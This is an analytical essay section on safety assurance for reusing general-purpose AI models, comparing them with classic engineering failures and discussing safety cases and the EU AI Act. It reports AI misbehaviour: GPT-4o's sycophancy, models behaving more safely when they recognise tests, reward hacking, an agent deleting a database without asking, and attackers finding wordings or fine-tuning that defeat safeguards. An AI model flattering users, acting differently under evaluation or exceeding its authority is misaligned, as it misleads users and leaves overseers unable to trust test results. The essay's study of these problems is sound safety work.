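The text given to a language model has no such scale, so no single threshold can separate safe inputs from unsafe ones, as it can for numbers. This is a bigger problem than the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different sequences of 20 words, but a 64-bit number also has too many values to test one by one. In the British trial of medical chatbots, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and received opposite advice. A developer can limit the length or language of the input, but both messages would have passed any such limit.

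The other half of the contract, a precise guarantee, is missing too. The nearest thing OpenAI has to a specification is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case, and gives four reasons why the company's models do not fully follow it:

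- Training may lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- Real use includes rare situations that no training process can cover completely.
- A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns models against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants.

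This is sensible guidance, but an integrator cannot calculate a model's behavior from it. Jackson could work out from the lift's specification and two facts about the shaft that the car would stop a quarter of an inch low. An integrator cannot work out from "exercise good judgment" what a model will do when a patient's list of medicines is incomplete, and has to test the model to find out.

For critical systems, engineers rely on a thorough understanding of how a component works inside, as well as on tests. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider such an understanding infeasible for AI at present, because its behaviour develops experimentally from a limited set of training examples and its inner workings are opaque. They also regard current AI as unreliable enough to be a significant source of ordinary component failures. Such failures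 make false assumptions harder to find. At Warsaw, investigators could rule out a broken aircraft and look for the assumption that had failed, but when a model gives a bad answer, the model alone may be the cause.

New uses also appear after release. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and he needed to learn very little about codebreaking. A list of uses written when the model came out in early September would probably have left this one out, even though OpenAI may well have expected the model to be good at such puzzles. This use is harmless, but people can find harmful ones in the same way. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun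 to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

All this makes reusing a model more dangerous than reusing the navigation unit was. The Ariane partners failed to write down a limit they could have stated in one line, whereas a model's developer may not know where the model's limits are.

### Changes made by the integrator

Many integrators *fine-tune* a model, which means they train it further on their own examples to make it better at a particular job. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training even if the examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety.

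*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports tests on two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that were fine-tuned on mathematics problems, sentences labelled by sentiment, and computer code. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often, and adding some harmful examples to the data made the problem worse. The paper treats this as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses something it learned earlier while learning something new, and tests training methods meant to preserve the earlier learning.

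AECL knew that it had left the Therac-20's interlocks out of the Therac-25, even if it misjudged what they did. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters to patients may not know that it has weakened a safeguard. Screening the letters for harmful content would not help, because they contain none. When someone modifies a reusable software component, the FAA requires an analysis of what the change affects. The clinic could not easily do this, because fine-tuning adjusts numbers that the model uses for many tasks at once, and the model has no separate safety routine that could be left untouched.

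Fine-tuning therefore adds a danger that integrators of older components seldom faced in this form. But it is one of the easier ones to manage, because integrators know when they have fine-tuned a model and can repeat the safety tests before using it. The experiments on Llama 2 and Mistral do not show how much protection the largest current models would lose from fine-tuning.

### Changes made by the supplier

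An integrator that changes nothing can still end up with a different model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates:

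1. On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, OpenAI released the update.
2. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm.
3. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

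The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

CrowdStrike now releases its updates to small groups of computers first, and this works because a crashed computer is hard to miss. OpenAI's similar trial on a few users could not have worked as well, because people tend to approve of being flattered, so the fault improved the measured results. A staged release can catch an unforeseen problem only if the problem shows up in something the supplier measures.

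OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Someone who tested ChatGPT on the Wednesday would have had no notice that the results might not apply on the Friday. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the distribution of updates as a separate risk for AI provided as a global service, and they mention the CrowdStrike crash. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to explain their known limitations, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other measurements look good.

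Provider updates make reusing a general-purpose AI model more dangerous than reusing the navigation unit, whose software stayed the same between launches unless the project changed it. But the GPT-4o update was to OpenAI's own product, so it is weak evidence of how often updates break other companies' products.

### Tests that the model can recognise

If engineers had fed the Ariane navigation unit accurate simulated flight signals on the ground, it would have responded as it did in flight, because it could not distinguish a test from a real flight. For a conventional component to detect a test, someone has to write code for it, and a reviewer can find that code. Language models, however, have acquired some ability to distinguish tests from real use without anyone programming it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

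*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about where each one came from. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. The three Anthropic models, for example, scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89 in order of release.

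The study measured whether models can recognise a test when someone asks them to, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on that is divided:

- Studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found that models refused more, and scored better on safety, when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. In other experiments, researchers altered the internal signals connected with recognising a test, and this changed how often models complied with harmful requests.
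- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements had little effect on behaviour. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested will probably miss some cases in which they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote this, but says it is likely that they sometimes recognised a test without revealing it.

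The effect on test evidence could be large. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests it takes to be real and to 0.1% of those it takes to be tests, and that it is right 80% of the time about which is which. The results would be:

- In tests: 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%
- In real use: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%

The true rate is almost three times the measured 0.28%, and running a million more tests would only make that measurement more precise. Whether a request looks like a test is now one of the conditions in the operational profile that affect failure, and ordinary testing mostly covers requests that look like tests.

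Tests can also overstate how often a model will fail in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions will have no consequences. An integrator therefore cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator found its tests unusable and declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model said too often that it was being tested.

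OpenAI's October Spec is meant to remove this difference by instructing models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. Tests would be more informative if models followed this rule. But models could also recognise a test of whether they follow it, so developers need other evidence, such as records of real use or measurements of what happens inside the model. The usual remedy for unsafe reuse is to test the component in its new setting, and this difference weakens that remedy more than any of the others.

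### Failures shared across products and models

On Flight 501, two identical navigation units failed within a twentieth of a second of each other. Similarly, when many companies build products on one model, a fault in that model can appear in all of them, though the products' different instructions and safeguards may change its effects. A single change to a model can also reach many people, as the GPT-4o update showed.

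An integrator can have a second model, from another company, check the first, but this works well only if the two make different mistakes. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether real coding sessions, carried out by the same six models, were tests. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use. On a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (test), the average rating was 0.41 for those sessions and 0.60 for sessions by Google's models, although all the sessions were real.

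The average rating was similar whether a model judged work from its own family (0.498) or from another family (0.521). The researchers attribute most of the effect to the style of the transcripts, which apparently misled models from different companies in the same direction. The study tested only one kind of judgement, on a few dozen transcripts per pair of models, but a checking model would have to make that kind of judgement.

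*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) found large weaknesses common to the models it tested. Each of the 20 commercial models answered 25 provoking prompts on each of ten topics, and another AI model judged the answers. On average, 95.7% of answers on misinformation were safe, but only 24.3% of answers on privacy and impersonation were.

These averages show why a second model may add less protection than expected. If two models with average scores receive a set of prompts split equally between those two topics, each fails on 40% of the prompts. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But most of the failures are on privacy, where each model fails 75.7% of the time. Even if failures within each topic are independent, both models fail on about 29% of all the prompts ((0.757² + 0.043²) / 2).

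The example uses the best and worst topics, so it exaggerates the effect. Some of the common failures may also come from the test. Contreras's company sells the testing tool and wrote the rules, one of which forbids helping to impersonate anyone without "explicit, verifiable consent". A model normally can't verify consent, so it could follow its own developer's rules and still fail. All the models are older than those on sale in late 2026.

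Shared failures make reuse more dangerous for society as a whole, because many products can fail at the same time. The balance is less clear for a single integrator, because a widely used model also has more people who might notice a fault and report it, which helps the next customer.

### Users who look for weaknesses

Some users of AI models deliberately search for the conditions under which safeguards fail. The Therac-25 operator at Tyler, by contrast, accidentally triggered a fault that produced an overdose. The crews who fired Scuds at Dhahran were hostile, but the Patriot's clock drift did not depend on their knowing about it.

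A failure rate depends on how often each situation occurs, and an attacker chooses the situation. Suppose a safeguard fails for one wording in 10,000. Ordinary users will rarely use such a wording, but an attacker who tries 30,000 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for tests without failures. If the model responds consistently, the attacker can then reuse that wording and share it. Millions of harmless ordinary conversations are therefore almost no evidence of what an attacker can achieve.

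In Contreras's tests, even the best of the 20 models gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of the prompts. Many of the prompts were mild, such as a question about whether the Moon landing was staged, so the figure does not show what a skilled attacker could do. Attackers who can fine-tune a model can also get unsafe answers by training it on harmful examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that many critical systems are designed for trained operators, not for the general public. An integrator that puts a model on a public website has to plan for both untrained and hostile users. Misuse makes reuse more dangerous, and it also competes with other hazards for attention. OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a release in April 2025 were mostly about harm by malicious users, but the sycophantic update could do harm without any malicious user.

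### Noticing an unsuitable use

The Ariane unit could not report that its rocket was accelerating faster than the rocket it was designed for. A language model can respond to signs that something is wrong. If a user requests the dose of a medicine, the model can ask for the patient's age, warn that the list of other medicines looks incomplete, or refuse to answer.

The new Spec, in Mowshowitz's summary, encourages models to check with people who might regret a request on reflection, ask for clarification where needed, and offer safer alternatives. There is some evidence that such behaviour works when integrators or developers ask for it. In Google's trial, chatbots that questioned users about their symptoms were more accurate than one that let the user lead the conversation. In OpenAI's office tests, instructing one model to stop and ask cut its unwanted outcomes by more than half.

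But a model can respond only to the input it receives. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, how people will use its answer, or what safeguards exist outside it. It could detect that a question omits a patient's age, but not that the doctor who is supposed to review its drafts approves them without reading them. Many of the false assumptions in the classic accidents were of this second kind, about other equipment or what people would do.

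A model's judgement is also less reliable than an interlock. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have asked first but did not. Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz reads it, a model should warn people about a foolish decision but let them make it. Previously, only OpenAI could override the Spec's section on controlling side effects, but now a user can override it with an explicit instruction. That may change little in practice, but it means an integrator should not treat the section as a fixed barrier.

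Refusing can also be unsafe. Flight 501 was lost because its navigation units stopped working. A model that stops halfway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new system could leave patients without a booking in either system.

A model that catches half of the unsuitable requests it receives is still safer to reuse than a component that catches none, as long as the integrator does not respond by removing other safeguards.

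### Handling situations nobody specified

A general-purpose model can often do well outside the conditions its makers planned for, where a conventional component usually fails or does nothing useful. For example, researchers had been developing specialised AI to break historical ciphers, but a wave of solutions came after the release of general models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP in October 2026 that most of the ciphers on it had been cracked with AI since mid-September.

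This ability can protect people when an assumption is false. A program that expects dates in one format may misread a date in another, but a language model will often infer the intended date from the surrounding text. If a form asks for weight in kilograms and an adult patient enters 154, a model that also has the patient's height of 1.6 metres may recognise that the weight is probably in pounds. The software that read the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file was not built to make this kind of inference.

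But the ciphers are a favourable case, because anyone who knows the language can see whether the solution makes sense. Church also had Tomokiyo verify his result. The clinic's doctor cannot check a dose by how well the sentence reads. News reports about solved ciphers also leave out how many wrong solutions the models produced, so they give no failure rate. Some ciphers on the list remain unsolved, and Tomokiyo thinks the models have too little relevant data for them.

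Skill in a new situation also does not guarantee safe behaviour there. The tests in African languages showed that models could answer in a language but still refuse harmful requests less reliably in it. OpenAI similarly thinks that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics, but cannot by itself settle which trade-offs to make where values conflict.

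This difference reduces the danger where wrong answers are easy to recognise. It can increase the danger where they are hard to spot, because a fluent answer hides the fact that the input is unlike the model's training data, whereas the overflow on Ariane 5 produced an error.

### Correcting every deployment at once

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for problems across all its customers and change the model for everyone. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update about four days after completing its release. By contrast, the Army took 15 days to get corrected Patriot software to Dhahran, and AECL's final plan for fixing the Therac-25 came two years after the first overdose.

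This is a substantial advantage over older components, perhaps the largest. A correction can reach an integrator that has never read a change log. Discovering a false assumption in one product can also lead to protection in all the others. The FAA tries to achieve this through record-keeping, by making suppliers keep a list of every company that uses a component.

It works only for faults that the developer can see. OpenAI could tell from conversations that its model was flattering people, but it could not have told from a clinic's conversations that a dose was wrong for a particular child unless somebody reported what happened next. Speed also matters less when a single action does the damage, as when an agent deletes a database with one command. Four days was quick for correcting a chatbot's flattery, but it would be too late to prevent that kind of harm.

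A central correction carries the same risks as any other update. OpenAI spread its rollback over a day partly to avoid causing new problems. If an integrator had adjusted its instructions to suit the faulty version, the corrected version could behave unexpectedly in its product.

Anyone can download models such as Llama 2 and Mistral and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot change them. An integrator that does this avoids unannounced updates, but it has to find and install any corrections itself.

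## Dividing the safety argument between the model and each use

Developers have to decide whether to release a general-purpose model before most of its uses exist, and researchers disagree about what anyone can show about its safety at that point. Some argue that a model too weak to cause a given harm can't cause it in any product, so the developer can rule out that harm on its own. Others argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing how it will be used.

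### Harms that a model is too weak to cause

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The simplest argument is *inability*, the claim that the systems could not cause the catastrophe "in any realistic setting", even without restrictions. Written as an assume-guarantee contract, this argument would contain almost no assumptions for an integrator to check.

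For a bioweapon, the argument goes like this:

1. A *red team*, a group of experts who play the attacker, lists ways to misuse the model, such as asking a chatbot for detailed instructions.
2. The team designs harmless *proxy tasks* that the model would have to manage for any of those plans to work, such as answering questions about the relevant biology.
3. Developers train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out.
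4. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that attackers will not find much better plans than the red team did.

In the last step, the developer considers the environment again. People keep finding better ways to prompt a model and connect it to other software, and anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing the model on easier versions of the tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and software, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new safety case. The limits are assumptions of use, although the developer has to monitor them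 itself.

Their sketch also sets a target of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No feasible number of trial runs could demonstrate a rate that low, so the claim has to rest on what the model cannot do.

Clymer and colleagues think developers can use inability arguments without new research and that the evidence can be strong, but that these arguments work less well for more capable systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Its developer would instead have to argue that controls such as monitoring contain it, that it behaves well although it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser has assessed it as safe. Whether controls work depends on the setting, and a system that behaves well in tests may not do so in a new setting. So as models improve, inability arguments, which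 require the least knowledge of how a model will be used, cover fewer harms.

### Harms that depend on the use

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The model that writes it isn't given the attachment, so a developer could prevent this use only by stopping the model from writing emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites are a better defence.

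The essay is mainly about misuse, and its claim is narrower than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, and that developers should therefore train models to refuse requests for them. They also think it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from wrong legal or medical answers. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

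The phishing example is convincing about models that can write good emails, but it does not refute the inability argument, which is about models that lack an ability. The essay's remarks on bioweapons are more relevant. Much of the information is already online, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. A model that fails a biology quiz by a wide margin is probably little use to a terrorist, but passing a proxy task of this kind does not show that a model is dangerous.

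Safety engineers have a different objection. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash during testing. A safety case should likewise run from early design to decommissioning. They also ask when a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard if only catastrophes count as harm. For example, the clinic's wrong doses would never reach a threshold of thousands of deaths.

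However, the main claim in Feakins and colleagues' own worked example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example covers weapons and deception without naming a product, so they dispute how developers build a model-level argument more than whether one is possible. Buhl and colleagues also partly concede that safety depends on context. They suggest that a safety case may have to exclude uses such as medical diagnosis, or cover only specific applications, because nobody can assess every risk of open-ended use.

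The division depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | What a developer can show without knowing the use |
|---|---|
| Help with a weapon that is beyond the model's ability | The model fails the necessary tasks by a wide margin |
| Sexual images of children | How reliably the model refuses |
| Good behaviour only during tests | Whether there are signs of this, which would matter in every use |
| Emails for fraud | Very little, because an honest person may want the same email |
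| A wrong dose for a child | Error rates on test questions, but not how many errors reach patients |

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call work on a model's general abilities *upstream* safety and work on a system in its setting *downstream* safety. Some safety requirements depend on the setting as well as the system's abilities. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it uses on frail people. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable the robot before maintenance staff approach.

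They also note that engineers of safety-critical systems may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours, whereas in tests of AI models, attackers have got past the safeguards tens of per cent of the time. They add that whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use.

To connect the two kinds of work, they propose *deviation classes*, general ways for a model to go wrong. One is *distributional shift*, in which a model meets conditions unlike those in its training. Another is *reward hacking*, in which it satisfies the measure of success without doing what people wanted. The integrator then works out what each class would mean in its system. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can still read them from far enough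 away.

The classes would work like the guide words that engineers apply to signals and flows, but McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. It is much harder to say what a general-purpose model is deviating from than what a pipe is supposed to carry. They suggest deriving classes from red-team results and automating much of the work, since manual analysis could not keep up with new models. They report no trial of the method.

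Some dangers do not fit this scheme because they spread across many systems. When an airliner's engine bursts, the fragments can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Aviation engineers analyse such events separately, as *particular risks*. McDermid and colleagues would do the same for the theft of a model or a simultaneous failure of the booking systems for every form of transport.

### The modules of the BIG Argument

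Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, combine both kinds of work in one structure. The letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure has four types of module:

- an ethical argument about who benefits from the AI and who bears the risk
- a system argument about the hazards of a particular product in its setting
- a purpose-specific model argument about a model trained or adapted for one job
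- a general-purpose model argument about abilities and safeguards that matter in any use

The ethical argument rests on one or more system arguments, and each of those rests on one or more model arguments. A purpose-specific argument can rest on a general-purpose one. For example, an integrator that lets the model look up the company's own documents can justify this in the purpose-specific argument. In principle, many integrators could reuse the same general-purpose argument, but each would have to write its own system argument.

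The system argument must show that the product is safe enough both inside and outside its planned operating context. Engineers identify the hazards, derive safety requirements from them and assign some of these to the model. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that controls blood pressure can injure the patient. Clinicians had made a large change in 3% of 2,160 recorded cases, but the model recommended large changes in 35% of them. Researchers reduced this to 8% by changing the model's inputs and penalising large changes during training. Tracing a hazard back to the training can therefore improve a model, but this evidence comes from past records, not from treating patients, and the model had only one purpose.

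For general-purpose models, the structure adapts the scheme of Clymer and colleagues. For each dangerous ability, the developer argues either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues think developers should show with high confidence that models do not hide their behaviour during tests, whatever the use, and that people should assess the remaining risk as soon as they know the setting. This is a sensible compromise, but they acknowledge that research on such arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage and lacks independent scrutiny. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan build on the structure for integrators that use closed models in safety-critical settings, and warn that such models can be too complex for established methods.

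### A model that drafts voyage plans

McDermid and colleagues mention voyage planning for ships as a possible use of a fine-tuned language model but do not develop the example. Suppose a shipping company uses a general-purpose model to draft plans for a crewed ship. The model receives chart data, tide tables, notices of new dangers and the ship's *draught* (how deep it sits in the water). It returns a route with times and speeds. A conventional program then checks the depth along the route, and an officer approves the plan.

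The main hazard is running aground, so the company requires at least 2 metres of water under the ship. A moving ship also sinks slightly lower, an effect called *squat*. On one part of the route, the calculation is:

12.0 (charted depth) + 1.5 (tide) − 10.2 (draught) − 0.8 (squat) = 2.5 metres

The plan is safe, but if the ship leaves three hours late and the tide has dropped to 0.3 metres, only 1.3 metres are left. The model made no mistake, and no test of it could have revealed the problem.

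The developer could support a claim about how the model handles information. It might show that a named version omits a listed danger from at most one draft in 500, provided that the input is in English, in a stated format and no longer than 50 pages. It could also describe general weaknesses, which the company would translate into questions about ships:

| Weakness the developer reports | What the company asks |
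|---|---|
| Overlooks items in long documents | Could a plan ignore the notice about a new wreck? |
| Fills gaps with plausible inventions | Could it make up a tide for a port missing from the table? |
| Relies on old knowledge from training | Could it use a shipping lane that has since moved? |
| Meets a target in an unintended way | Could it save fuel by cutting safety margins? |

The company has to show that the whole arrangement prevents groundings. Its argument can use the developer's figure only if several assumptions hold:

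| Assumption | Who can make it true | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| The input has the format and length that the developer tested | The company's programmers | Reject any other input |
| The model is the version that the company tested | Developer and company | Compare the version name on every request |
| The charts and notices are current | The company's chart department | Refuse data older than the latest update |
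| The draught is correct | The crew | Read the marks on the hull before departure |
| The ship leaves on time | The crew | Recalculate after a delay of 30 minutes |
| The officer really checks the plan | The company's managers | Occasionally insert a plan with a known error |

The developer can influence only one of these assumptions, the version. It could warn the company about the input and the version, but it has no reason to know about draughts or departure times.

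### Keeping the assumptions true

A table like this is useful only if somebody acts on it. Feakins and colleagues recommend *hazard logs* to track an organisation's hazards and the actions against them, and a *risk owner* who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The shipping company could track its assumptions in the same log, with a named person responsible for each. If the company started sending ships through shallower ports, the owner of the tide assumption would have to decide whether 30 minutes was still the right limit.

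Finding the assumptions requires knowing how people work. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose that an organisation gather this knowledge before it chooses tests. The organisation asks the people who will use, manage or be affected by the AI what matters to them, and records their answers in a *Context Brief*. The brief covers the workflow, its constraints and the remaining uncertainties, and separates questions that can be answered by testing the model from those that require observation in the workplace.

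Holmes and colleagues give the example of a rail operator that wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. Managers ask, among other things, whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, which a test of the rankings alone could not show. Holmes and colleagues consider interviews necessary because documents tend to omit time pressure and informal workarounds. Habli and colleagues describe a study of drug infusions in intensive care that supports this view. The written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in emergencies the prescription sometimes comes afterwards. Software that enforced the written rule could delay urgent treatment. The rail example is only an illustration, though, and Holmes and colleagues give no evidence that organisations with a Context Brief have fewer failures.

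Independent layers of protection have better support. On the Therac-20, separate circuits blocked the same software fault that killed patients on the Therac-25. Suppose the voyage model drafts an unsafe plan once in 200 voyages, the depth program misses one such plan in 1,000, and the officer misses one in 10. If these failures are independent, an unsafe plan gets through once in 2 million voyages. But suppose that on one voyage in 10,000 the chart lacks a newly discovered shoal on the route. The model, program and officer all rely on that chart, so the rate rises to about one in 10,000, 200 times as high, and would stay almost the same even if the model never made a mistake.

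McDermid and colleagues warn that an AI checker may add little if the integrator fine-tunes it from the same model that does the task. They also suggest recording an incident each time a safeguard steps in. The shipping company could count the plans that its depth program rejects. A sudden increase would warn it of a problem before any ship ran aground, just as the Therac-20's blown fuses could have given a warning.

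A run-time check can also test whether an assumption still holds. Habli and colleagues describe monitors that restrict a drone's AI to safe changes of direction, or switch to a simpler function when the AI performs badly. Such a monitor needs something to compare the output with. The depth program can use the chart, but no program has a correct answer to use when checking whether a route is wise in tomorrow's weather. Habli and colleagues note the same difficulty with image classifiers, because nobody supplies the correct label during use.

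Buhl and colleagues want each safety case to state which changes to the model or its deployment require an updated case. The shipping company's case should include a new model version among these changes. If the company tested 600 plans and found none unsafe, the 3/n rule would support a claim that at most one plan in 200 is unsafe. The company could use the new version to redraft plans for past voyages and check them with the depth program, so repeating the test would take little work. The program would check only depth, so people would still have to review a sample of the plans for other dangers.

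There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that few empirical studies exist. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, write that industries adopt them because they seem reasonable. They add that a safety case can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

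Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. McDermid, Jia and Habli saw considerable merit in this, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan later objected that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence had reviewed the method and rejected it. Specialists in safety cases, including Habli, who worked on both papers, have therefore not settled how best to challenge a safety case.

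### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also divides duties between the model and its uses. A developer of general-purpose models has duties that apply whatever its customers build, including giving integrators the information listed in Annex XII. Other duties depend on the use. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment. The *provider* of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and design it for human oversight. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties.

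A deployer becomes a provider when it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an article on a specialist news site. If the rail operator buys a tool intended for ranking applicants, the tool's maker is the provider, but if its staff start ranking applicants with a general office chatbot, the operator takes on the provider's duties even though it hasn't changed any code.

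Under Article 25, as the EU adopted it in 2024, the original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A chatbot company could avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms, leaving the operator with a provider's duties but less of the information it needs to fulfil them.

Different rules apply to a company that adapts the model itself. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The clinic that fine-tunes a model on its letters would be far below this threshold, but even that little training can weaken the model's safeguards. The amount of computing power used is therefore a poor guide to whether the developer's safety evidence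 still applies.

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They moved the deadline for most high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws to August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for Annex III uses did not change. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect.

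For the next year, EU authorities can enforce the duties for a general-purpose model but not most of the duties for its high-risk uses. Older laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

The voyage planner is probably not on the high-risk list, because the transport entry in Annex III covers road traffic. Maritime authorities would have to ask the shipping company for its evidence. McDermid and colleagues favour this arrangement, with national AI regulators advising each industry's authorities and handling risks that span several industries.
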